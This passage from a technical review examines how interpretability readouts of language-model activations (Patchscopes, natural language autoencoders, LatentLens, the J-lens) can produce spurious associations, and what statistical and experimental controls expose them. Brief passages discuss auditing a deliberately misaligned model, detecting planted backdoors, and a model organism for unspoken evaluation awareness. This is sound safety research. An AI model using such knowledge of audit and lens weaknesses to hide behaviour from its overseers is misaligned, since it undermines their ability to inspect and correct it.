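| 5 | the title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales, no particular person |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates, her marriage and her humanitarian work | Diana |

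In the first layers, the activation at "Wales" represents little more than the word itself, because attention has had few opportunities to bring in the words before it. "A country in the United Kingdom" may therefore be a fair description of the activation, but it would be spurious to conclude that the prompt is about Wales or that the model represents it that way. For "Alexander the Great", the descriptions begin with Great Britain and the Great Depression before they reach Alexander. The early activations probably encoded little more than "Great" and the decoder completed it, which would make "Britain" a readout artefact.

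The description at layer 6 is correct, but it does not show that the activation encodes Diana's dates or her husband. The activation only has to identify her, since Vicuna can add the rest from its training. Vicuna could in principle have guessed even her name, because she is probably the most famous Princess of Wales. The impersonal description at layer 5 is evidence against this, since Vicuna could have made the same guess there. Testing "Catherine, Princess of Wales" would be a more direct check. The experiment also can't show whether the model uses any of these facts, because it changes nothing in the original run.

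Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a question-answering dataset, and scored the descriptions by their overlap with Wikipedia's. Overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. It was much lower for obscure subjects, which could mean either that the activations encode less about them or that the decoder has learned less about them. When they inserted activations from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B, the descriptions generally improved, but the improvement may come from facts stored in the larger model rather than from the activations.

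### Nearest neighbours in a corpus

In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) describe activations with existing text instead of having a decoder write a description. They run a large collection of sentences through the language model and store the activations of the words in context. To describe a new activation, they find the stored ones that point in the most similar direction and return the words and sentences they came from. The comparison covers activations from several layers and does not use the unembedding matrix.

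LatentLens was built for models that process images. In these models, a small network converts each patch of an image into a vector, and a language model processes the vectors as if they were tokens. The corpus was about three million image captions. For a patch showing a building, one of the nearest neighbours was "stories", from a caption about a building with many stories. For an image containing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a guess at the word after "couch".

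Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether at least one of the top five words for each patch was related to the image. Averaged over 15 models, it found a related word for 68 per cent of patches with LatentLens and 24 per cent with the logit lens. A related word could name something visible in the patch, something elsewhere in the image or a looser association, so the test measures relevance to the image and does not establish that the particular activation encodes the concept. Krojer and colleagues say that they have not studied whether the interpretations affect what the model does, and that the choice of corpus may influence the results.

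The corpus can also supply associations that the activation does not encode. One patch of a clock tower matched "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks. The activation at "clocks" may partly reflect the earlier words in the caption, but the match is no evidence that the image patch encodes gold. Similarly, if most captions about basketball in a corpus described Chicago Bulls players, an activation that encoded only "basketball player" would probably return one of those captions, and "Chicago" would be a readout artefact. Krojer and colleagues' main test could not detect such errors because they showed the judge only the matched words, after finding that full sentences distracted it.

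### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the decoder and add a second model that checks its output. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short text z. The reconstructor receives only the text and computes a vector from it, AR(z). Both start as copies of the model under study, and training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

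L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Reconstruction quality is usually reported as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation. The paper's autoencoders, which Anthropic trained on its Claude models, reached 0.6 to 0.8.

If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text, the text must contain much of the information in the activation, but what it says can still be false. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the names "Boston" and "Chicago" whenever the activation encoded either city. The reconstructor would learn the swap, L would be as low as before, and every mention of either city would be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

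The verbalizer's text stays close to ordinary meaning mostly because of how training starts. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes the features a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbalizer and the reconstructor learn from these summaries before training on L begins, with a penalty on large changes in the verbalizer's wording. In some early runs without the summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved.

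Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the explanations for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it is unlikely that much of the information is hidden in word choice or order. These tests would not reveal the swap of Boston and Chicago, since a French translation would still name the wrong city.

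An independent experiment shows how much the initial summaries affect the accuracy of an autoencoder's explanations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post from the MATS research programme, describes an autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5-7B, starting from summaries that Claude had been asked to make false. It explained 68 per cent of the variance, against 70 per cent for one that started from ordinary summaries. Claude then judged the claims in the explanations against the text. It rated 0.7 per cent of them as true when the training had started from false summaries and 7.6 per cent when it had started from ordinary ones. The latter figure had been 21 per cent before the training on L, so optimizing the reconstruction made the explanations less accurate.

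This was a small model with little training data, and a few correct words may account for most of the variance explained. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the part of the summaries about that word explained 67 per cent of the variance. Anthropic's explanations are much more accurate. For the autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives accuracy rates of 64 per cent for claims about the theme of the text, 28 per cent for claims about named entities, such as places and authors, and 24 per cent for details.

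All these rates come from checking the explanation against the text, although the explanation is supposed to describe the activation. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, the text was about Korean historical records, and the explanation wrongly claimed that it mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The model may well have recalled the annals while reading, in which case the explanation was wrong about the text but correctly named an association that the activation carried. The verbalizer may just as well have added the best-known Korean chronicle on its own. Checking against the text counts both cases as the same error.

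Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more. The second effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Neither effect would reveal an association that the decoder adds consistently, such as "Chicago" at every token of a passage about Pippen.

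They also tested whether editing an explanation could change the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read "rabbit" from the activation, because adding a mouse direction might have changed the rhyme regardless.

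### Where the decoder's answers come from

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such descriptions contain anything that a reader of the original text could not supply. It groups Patchscopes with SelfIE (Chen and colleagues, 2024), which also inserts one activation into a prompt that asks for an interpretation. Its experiments compare Patchscopes with latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the decoder to answer questions and gives it the activations from every position in the text.

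They began with six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which sport an athlete plays. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question but no activations. The figures are average accuracies:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, even though Patchscopes was credited with a correct answer if any of its target layers produced one. High scores on these questions are therefore no evidence of access to the target model's knowledge, because a decoder that recovers only the athlete's name can recall the sport from its own knowledge. The decoders may still have used the activations.

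Li and colleagues then checked that the activations preserve enough of the text to answer the questions. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15, and had Llama answer from the reconstruction alone. Llama named a country's currency correctly 82 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for LIT, and an athlete's sport 76 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for LIT. When the separate model used a single activation instead of all of them, its reconstructions were less accurate, and Llama's answers matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks.

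To separate the two models' knowledge, they needed facts that only the target model had learned. They wrote biographies of invented people, trained the target model on them and left the decoder as it was. In one version, attributes such as country and favourite food fit the stereotypes that go with each name. A shuffled version assigns the same attributes at random, and a fantasy version uses invented attributes as well as invented people. For country of origin, Llama scored as follows:

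| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the shuffled facts, the decoders' answers matched the original stereotypes better than what the target model had learned, so LIT's 72 per cent does not by itself show successful decoding. A decoder can produce a country that fits the name but is absent from the text and contradicts what the target model learned.

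The zeros for the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The decoders would have had to produce invented names they had never encountered, which is a hard test. They may also have failed partly because the activations did not encode the facts clearly, even though the target model had learned them. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time.

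That follow-up also tested the reverse arrangement, in which only the decoder had learned the fantasy facts. Patchscopes averaged 37 per cent over the six attributes and LIT 27, compared with 35 and 24 when both models had learned the facts. Li and colleagues note that a faithful decoder should have scored zero when only the decoder had learned them, because the target model had no information about these people. Lucky guesses among so few possible answers probably account for part of both scores, but neither method did better when the target model had also learned the facts.

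Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, and their models had only eight billion parameters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their verbalizer has less to guess from, since it receives a single activation and no question that might suggest an answer. They concede that it could still infer things the activation does not encode. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so the two models' knowledge overlaps almost completely. Even when auditing agents used an autoencoder to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, the verbalizer's starting weights already contained the planted knowledge.

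A commenter in the online discussion of Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens paper reported a more favourable result from an informal test. The commenter took vectors for known concepts, split each into its J-space component and the remainder, and injected the parts separately into Llama-70B. After the remainder was injected, the model never named the concept when asked what it noticed, but Anthropic's autoencoder named it almost every time. There were no false positives in four controls: no injection, a random vector inside the J-space, a random vector outside it, and a wrong label.

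The concept in this test was not in the text, so the autoencoder must have read it from the activation rather than by reconstructing the prompt. Li and colleagues' experiments never established this for Patchscopes or LIT. But the injections were synthetic and very strong. They raised the log-probability of the concept's token by 21 nats, which multiplies its probability by more than a billion. Associations that a model recalls by itself are presumably much fainter and mixed with many others. Recognizing an injected concept also requires no knowledge that only the target model has, so the test doesn't contradict the results on invented people. Testing whether a verbalizer that correctly reads "Pippen" also adds "Chicago" from its own memory would require a different control.

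## What chance, word frequency and vocabulary geometry put on the list

A lens has no second language model that could add "Chicago" from memory, but it returns ten top words for any vector, even a meaningless one. A word on the list is less surprising the more often it would appear there anyway.

### Matches from random numbers

Take a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a typical size for recent models, and suppose that each token's score is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For N draws, the highest score is on average about

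√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 1.15) / (2√(2 ln N))

For N = 150,000 this is 4.88 − 0.39, or about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. The tenth-highest score is about 3.8. With 150,000 draws, some word will nearly always score about 4.5, but that score looks like a strong finding because a single draw reaches it only about three times in a million.

Suppose someone is looking for signs of basketball and would accept any of 200 tokens as related, counting plurals and capitalized forms separately. Each slot on a random list has a 200 in 150,000, or 1 in 750, chance of holding one of them. Reading the top ten tokens in 25 layers at 100 positions covers 25 × 100 × 10 = 25,000 slots, so about 33 of them will match by chance. A figure showing only the best five matches would look convincing. Even one particular token, such as "Chicago", has a 15 per cent chance of appearing somewhere in those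 slots. If the person chooses a single top-ten list before looking, the chance that it contains any related token is only about 1 in 75.

Neuroscientists met this problem in 2009, when Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, an older language model from Google, using random weights. The paper tested whether BERT's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with the reviewers' verdicts, with a separate test for each layer and each of the main directions in which the activations varied. Some of these tests were significant, although the network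 had learned nothing.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 2,500 lists, a threshold of 5 per cent becomes 0.002 per cent. One related word in a list of ten (probability 1.3 per cent) or two (0.008 per cent) would not be significant, but three (0.00003 per cent) would.

This calculation assumes that every slot is an independent draw in which all tokens are equally likely. Real readouts violate both assumptions. Each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold similar activations, and a word that gets onto the list by accident in layer 20 will probably still be there in layer 21. In the extreme case where each position has the same list in all 25 layers, the expected number of matches is still 33, but they come in blocks of 25. There is then a 15 per cent chance of finding 75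 or more matches, which would be practically impossible with independent slots.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) decoded the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the original, looking for words that would reveal what fine-tuning had changed. The J-lens gave the target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely did better once they combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them. Layers that agree on a word are therefore not independent evidence for it.

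### Words that rise together

Related words also appear together within a list. In an informal experiment, a forum user told Qwen 27B to think of sea creatures while copying a sentence about a letter. At a single "the", the J-lens lists included 22 words on the theme, among them "whale", "lobster", "fishermen", "ocean" and "Ocean". These words count as one finding because they share a theme.

The grouping follows from the form of the J-lens vectors. Gong and colleagues write the one for token w at layer ℓ as

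d_ℓ(w) = J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w

Here u_w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and Γ contains the learned weights of the final normalization. Because J_ℓ and Γ are the same for all tokens, two tokens with nearly equal rows have nearly equal directions, and their scores rise and fall together whatever the activation encodes.

Suppose the scores of two tokens have a correlation of 0.8 across random activations. If the first token comes top by chance with a score of 4.5, the second has an expected score of 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Its chance of exceeding 3.8 and joining the top ten is about 37 per cent, compared with about 1 in 15,000 for an unrelated token. So one of the three basketball words that passed the Bonferroni threshold may have done so by chance, and the other two because their scores are correlated with it.

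The length of a token's direction also matters, because longer directions give more variable scores. A token whose direction is 20 per cent longer than the others is about 26 times as likely as any one of them to score above 4.5 on a random activation.

*Sparse Readout Prism* offers a way to see what tokens share. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Most researchers train such networks on activations, but this one learns from the rows of the unembedding matrix. It rewrites the row for token v as

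w_v = μ + Σ z_v,i d_i + r_v

The vector μ is the average row, and each d_i is a direction that many tokens can share, called a feature. The coefficient z_v,i is the amount of feature i in the row, and r_v is the remainder. In the main experiments, a row can use at most 256 features. The score is the inner product of the row with the vector that the lens passes to the unembedding matrix, so it splits into one part for each feature, one for the average and one for the remainder, with no change to the lens.

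The paper's opening example is the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", run on Qwen3.5-2B. The logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The features account for 20.43 points and the remainder for −0.06, and the largest contributions come from features for software defects. Both meanings of "bug" share one row, so the word's score alone does not show which meaning the activation supports. In a text about insects, features for insects contribute more to "bug", and they presumably raise "insect" as well. If someone sees "bug" in a readout from a text about gardening and concludes that the model has detected a programming error, that reading is spurious, and splitting the score into feature contributions would expose the mistake.

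To check that the features distinguish meanings in general, the researchers tested 20 ambiguous words in sentences that the dictionary had not been tuned on. They used a set of training sentences to select eight features for each meaning, then assigned every new sentence to the meaning whose features contributed most. This method was right 90 per cent of the time on Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 41 per cent when they shuffled the labels in the training sentences. However, dictionaries trained from different random starting points can reproduce the same score and still divide it differently among their features.

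### The text behind the lens

A J-lens also depends on the text used to compute its average Jacobian, a dependence *Sparse Readout Prism* calls corpus conditionality. If only that text changes, the lens may rank different tokens first for the same activation.

The paper tested this on Ministral-3-8B, an open model from Mistral. The researchers computed two J-lenses from separate sets of 100 English texts and two from separate sets of 100 Chinese texts, then applied all four to the same activations from 80 prompts. Two lenses for the same language gave different top tokens on 1 to 10 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer, while an English and a Chinese lens differed on 64 to 100 per cent. The same-language pairs are the control, because they show how much of the difference comes from the choice of texts alone.

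More text does not seem to solve the problem. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed about as often with 300 texts each as with 100. English and German lenses disagreed on 27 to 87 per cent of prompts, even though the two languages share a script and the researchers had excluded words that look alike in both.

In many of these disagreements, the two lenses return different words for the same concept. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, one lens returned "London" and the other returned the Chinese name for London, and the same feature contributed most to both scores. When the top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most to both in 44 per cent of cases on Qwen and about 60 per cent on Ministral. In some of the other cases, the lenses may have returned words for different concepts.

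Fitting texts can differ in topic as well as language. A lens computed from sports pages might well link basketball to Chicago more closely than one computed from recipes. *Sparse Readout Prism* suggests a similar experiment for safety audits, in which researchers would vary how often the fitting text discusses the oversight of AI and compare the resulting scores on identical activations. Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can partly check for such effects by computing the lens twice from different kinds of text and keeping only the words that appear both times. For Qwen3.5-9B, computing each lens from 100 texts took about 11 hours on one graphics processor.

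### Common words and constant scores

GPT-2's final normalization ends by adding a learned constant vector. The unembedding matrix turns this vector into a fixed score for each token, which is part of every readout regardless of the activation. Someone who tried to replicate the J-lens results on the smallest GPT-2 compared these scores with the logarithm of each token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. The correlation was 0.66, close to the 0.67 that a forum user had estimated. Common tokens therefore tend to start with higher scores.

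The experimenter then subtracted these constant points and measured how high each lens ranked the token the model went on to predict. In the first layer, that token's median rank out of 50,257 fell from 43 to 910 with the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the J-lens. Much of the apparent success in that layer had therefore come from the constant. Language models often predict common words, so a lens that favours common words will rank the predicted token well even if it extracts nothing from the activation. A rank of 40,992 is much worse than random guessing, so without the constant the J-lens was scoring common tokens below rare ones. In every layer, with or without the constant, the J-lens ranked the predicted token lower than the logit lens did.

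The forum user reports that removing the constant brings rarer and more specific words to the top of GPT-2's lists. On the smallest model, the typical word on the list then fell below the median frequency, but on GPT-2 Large it did not.

Whether to remove the constant depends on what the lens is for. The model includes the constant in its own predictions, so a lens used to predict the output should keep it. In a search for latent concepts, the constant pushes rare words, including most names, down the list. Models whose final normalization only rescales the vector have no constant of this kind, but they could still favour common words in other ways. For example, if all activations at a layer share a large average component, that component adds nearly the same amount to a given word's score in every list.

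The tuned lens has its own constant, b_ℓ, and its early-layer lists consist largely of common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* measured this on Wikipedia text in four models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in more than 75 per cent of cases, although these tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, another token had replaced about 80 per cent of these early top predictions. The paper interprets them as statistical guesses, made because common words are the best available prediction before the model has gathered any context.

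But the guesses might come from the lens, so the researchers compared the average probability that the tuned lens gives each token with the average in the model's final output, and found that they matched. They also retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B after reducing the weight of the word "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000. If "the" had ranked high only because it dominated the training, it should have dropped, but it was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. They add that a bias in the training loss should affect all layers, since every layer's map uses the same loss, but common words dominate only the early layers.

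This evidence does not quite rule out an artefact. A lens that did not use the activation and always returned the model's average probabilities would pass the first test perfectly, and it would always rank the most common token first. The tuned lens could come close to this through b_ℓ, which is the same for every text. In the second test, other common function words kept their full weight, and "the" may have risen with them if their rows are similar. On the third argument, the same bias could dominate the early layers and vanish later, because a lens needs to fall back on averages only where it can extract nothing better. Removing b_ℓ, or giving the lens activations from unrelated texts, would be a more direct test.

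In the same layers, the logit lens ranks mostly rare tokens first, so at least one of the two sets of lists must depend more on the decoder than on the activations.

### A few extreme numbers

In some models, a few entries of the activation, called outlier dimensions, are far larger than the rest. If one entry is 100 and the others are about 1 in an activation with 768 entries, as in the smallest GPT-2, the large entry makes up 93 per cent of the squared length. Dividing the whole vector by a number doesn't change that share. Unless the normalization's learned weights shrink this entry, the scores depend mainly on a single column of the unembedding matrix, and the top of the list looks much the same for every text.

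The attempted replication on GPT-2 produced an example of this by accident. The J-lens had ranked the model's predicted token worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers. The experimenter then kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each J-lens matrix and set the others to zero, after which the J-lens ranked the token better in 7 layers. But this trimmed lens produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries belonged to two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions. Since commas and other common tokens are often near the top of the model's real predictions, a nearly constant list of filler got a good score. Reading the top tokens was enough to reveal the error, which did not show in the average rank.

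Extreme values can also distort the lens while researchers are computing it. The first positions in a text often act as attention sinks, meaning that later positions attend to them heavily whatever they contain, and the sinks' activations have unusual statistics. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the published J-lens code leaves out the first 16 positions of each prompt for this reason. On the smallest GPT-2, leaving out 32 positions instead of none improved the typical rank of the predicted token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. The logit lens still did much better, but this twentyfold change from one setting shows that early-layer lists can depend heavily on such choices.

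### Noise in the early layers

Readouts are least reliable in the early layers. Attention has brought in little context by then, and the J-lens's single matrix must approximate almost the whole network. The matrix is also an average over positions where the model does very different things, so effects that point in different directions cancel out, and what remains may be mostly noise.

The J++-lens, a variant by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, is designed to reduce the noise from averaging. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with weights chosen so that the lens finds intermediate answers on a set of practice questions. It also computes the derivatives in a way that keeps noise from building up backward through the layers. When Petrowitsch and colleagues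 decoded differences between models' weights, the J++-lens ranked the target word higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings. Some of the noise in ordinary J-lens lists seems to come from how researchers estimate the matrix, although these results cover all layers, not just the early ones.

Soon after Gurnee and colleagues published their paper, forum users who tried the J-lens on a Qwen model in a public demonstration saw offensive words, many of them sexual, in the early layers. The words seemed unrelated to the topic or to the position in the text, and their appearance has no accepted explanation. One user joked that the model spent an eighth of its computation on pornography before starting the task. Taken literally, that would be a spurious reading.

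Two users made much the same guess, that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches chat models, among other things, to avoid such words. The vague activations of early layers might then happen to align with the tokens that this training suppressed most strongly. One of the two noted that Google's Gemma did not show the pattern, though another user had seen some obscenities in the lists for words in Gemma 3 12B's reply. Applying the lens to a version of Qwen from before the feedback training would test the guess. If the words still appeared, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, for instance in a constant component of the activations that points towards their rows.

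### Controls

No single control accounts for all three of chance, word frequency and vocabulary geometry. A good control recreates one of these effects without the concept in question, so researchers can see how often the word appears anyway.

| Possible reason for the word | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many lists and many acceptable words | Choose words, layers and positions before looking | Whether the chosen words are common on all lists |
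| Frequency, constants, outliers | Count the word in readouts from unrelated texts, or subtract the constant | Whether the activation encodes this concept or a similar one |
| Similar rows | Use matched prompts that keep the topic but change the fact | Whether the model uses the fact |
| Fitting text | Recompute the lens from other text | Biases that all the fitting texts share |
| Structure present without learning | Randomize the model's layers | Errors that arise only in trained layers |

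Suppose a comparison with unrelated texts finds "Chicago" in the top ten for 60 per cent of sentences about Scottie Pippen and 50 per cent of sentences about gardening. The first figure is then little evidence that the word is specific to Pippen. It is best to swap whole texts, keeping each text's positions and layers together, so that a word can persist through many layers in the control as it can in the real data. Random vectors are quicker to produce, but simple ones lack the outliers and shared components of real activations, so they will make many artefacts look like findings.

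Unrelated texts, such as ones about gardening, can't separate "Chicago" from "basketball", because they involve neither. Separating them takes a matched prompt, such as the same sentence about Larry Bird, who played basketball for Boston. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the same idea to whole models. They planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoored model, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger first or second in several backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control models. The method had therefore detected something the model had learned to recognize rather than a backdoor. The controls also exposed a second false detection, in which refusal words had seemed to reveal a backdoor.

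Two studies of lenses limit the choices researchers can make after seeing the data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether J-lens readouts can predict the behaviour of a model built for research on unspoken awareness of being tested. It adds up the probabilities of a group of words about evaluation and, in one version, subtracts the total for a control group of words, which cancels out anything that raises both totals equally. It takes its layers from the range that Gurnee and colleagues had already reported, 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth, so the outcomes in the new data could not influence that choice. The study still takes readouts at 11 points in each text, and a result from the best of the 11 would need a correction for that selection.

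*U-Space* (2026), which uses a J-lens to study uncertainty in language models, is stricter about layers and fixes the readout at two-thirds of the depth in every model, for example at layer 40 of 60. It also reports scores matched for length, a sensible precaution for any lens study that searches whole texts, because a longer text has more positions where a word can appear by chance.

The best precedent for the control with random layers comes from work on sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with either learned or random weights. A second language model described what each feature responded to, then tried to use the description to identify which highlighted tokens had actually activated the feature. In the largest model they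 tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers replaced the input vectors with fresh noise at every token, the scores fell almost to chance. A random network evidently preserves enough of its input to yield features that are easy to describe.

In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in the random models continued to respond to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both how abstract a feature is and how well a description fits it.

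One of their random versions would suit a lens particularly well, because it keeps the trained embedding and unembedding matrices and randomizes everything in between. The activation at Pippen's name would still contain the trained starting vector for its last token, but no layer could add any learned information about him. If "Chicago" still reached the top ten, the association would come from how the two matrices arrange words. The logit lens would work unchanged, but a J-lens would need a new average Jacobian for the random model. No published lens study seems to have done this. For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a comparison with randomized networks eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects substantially smaller. The paper also suggests randomizing one block of layers at a time. With a lens, this could show which layers "Chicago" depends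 on.

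## Published readouts that name places, authors and languages absent from the text

Even a list that passes every control for chance and vocabulary geometry can name things the text never mentions, because models retrieve facts that the task may not require. Published examples involve athletes, musicians, countries, the people who produced a text, and languages, which are the best-studied case.

### What a model recalls at a name

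In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why so many associations appear at once. At "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the previous one, "Michael". The multilayer perceptrons use this combination to look up associations stored in the model, including basketball but also Chicago, and add them to the activation. This happens before the model reaches the word "sport". The model needs one of these facts only at "of", when attention fetches it from the earlier position.

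Looking up everything about a subject early is probably useful on average. Nanda points out that an article about Jordan is more likely to mention basketball stadiums, so the sport can affect many predictions besides the answer to a question about it. "Chicago" therefore needs no special explanation when it appears in a readout at "Jordan", and its rank there is weak evidence of its relevance.

The list still shows only some of what the model recalls. Nanda expects "basketball" to have one consistent direction at each layer, because many parts of the network write this concept and many others read it. If only one part writes a fact and only one other part reads it, they may use a direction that the rest of the network doesn't. The J-lens would probably miss such a fact, since it averages over many contexts. Its lists should therefore be more likely to include facts that are useful in many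 places, such as an athlete's sport and city.

The readouts also change quickly from one position to the next. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and counted, at each comma, how many of the words ranked in the J-lens's top 25 at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had already read appeared at each comma, and only one or two at any single layer. Older words dropped out, although attention could still have retrieved them from their original positions. So "Chicago" may appear in the readout at "Jordan" and be missing three words later without the model having lost it.

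When all 80 words came from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few words, including words the model had not yet reached. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the category through its members rather than remembering each word separately. A city can also get onto a list this way. In a text that mentions Boston, "Chicago" might appear only because it is also a large American city.

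A ranked list doesn't show how a word is related to the name either. Hernandez and colleagues, whose work Gurnee and colleagues describe as a forerunner of the J-lens, used a separate linear map for each relation. The map for "plays instrument" turns the activation for "Miles Davis" into "trumpet". They built each map by averaging the Jacobian of the attribute with respect to the person over a handful of examples. The J-lens also averages Jacobians, but over general text, and it scores the whole vocabulary.

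Suppose someone also built a map for "was born in". Applied to the same activation, it should give "Illinois":

R_instrument h → trumpet
R_birthplace h → Illinois

The vector h is the same in both lines, so the choice of map determines which associated word is returned. A map can also supply part of the answer itself. If the instrument map's examples were mostly jazz musicians, it might return "trumpet" for anyone connected with jazz. Testing it on John Coltrane, who played the saxophone, would help check for this.

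The J-lens doesn't identify how the words it lists are related. It might list "trumpet", "jazz" and "Illinois" together, and readers would need to know about Miles Davis to recognize his instrument, genre and birthplace. With an obscure person, they would have to guess. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the concepts are present but not how the model connects them.

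### Places, authors and origins

Most worked examples in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concern questions with a definite answer, arithmetic or the model's own conduct, but a few involve where a text takes place or who produced it. In these, the unstated word may describe the text's subject or its source, and a reader who confuses the two will misread a correct association.

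In the simplest case, the readout word names what the text is about. One prompt says, "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower", which implies France without naming it. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. They then deleted the J-lens direction for "France" in the layers between 38% and 54% of the model's depth. Across 63 prompts of this kind, the model could still name the implied concept, but when asked to avoid it, the model failed about five times as often as before. The activations therefore carried the concept, but at those layers only the avoidance task depended on it.

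When a prompt mentions *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker* and asks what nationality their composer was, the model replies "Russian". Tchaikovsky's name takes several tokens, so the J-lens could list at most a fragment such as "tch". Gurnee and colleagues used their template lens, which has vectors for whole words, to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the activations, and the answer changed to "German". The question was about the composer, so identifying him was useful for answering it. A reader who finds an author's name on the list for a passage with no question attached can't assume that it affects the output in this way.

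Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the raw amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein. In the middle layers, the J-lens returned words for what the protein does, while the logit lens returned mostly noise and the tuned lens returned the next letter of the sequence. The input contained only amino-acid letters, with no mention of fluorescence, so the model had presumably learned this sequence or similar ones in training and recognized it much as it would a famous line of poetry.

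Two more examples come from ordinary documents like those in a model's training data. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to produce. Most predictions changed little. The exceptions they show include a quoted speech, where the prediction depended on the historical setting, and a species name, where it depended on the nationality of the botanist who first described the species. (Botanists often add this person's name to the Latin name, as a kind of author.) The deleted directions were often for words related to the setting or the nationality, and without them the model wrote fluent but more generic text, which suggests that it used the associations. But the researchers deleted ten directions together, so the result does not show which words mattered, and they chose the examples from positions where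 the deletion had made a difference.

The model can also use a fact about the source that is missing from the list. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in British spelling. When they asked it beforehand to predict the next word, it continued with "colour", but the dialect's name was among the top ten words at few or no positions. When they asked beforehand which dialect the passage was in, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage. So the model may be using British spelling even when "British" is absent from the list, and whether the word appears may depend on a question asked before the text.

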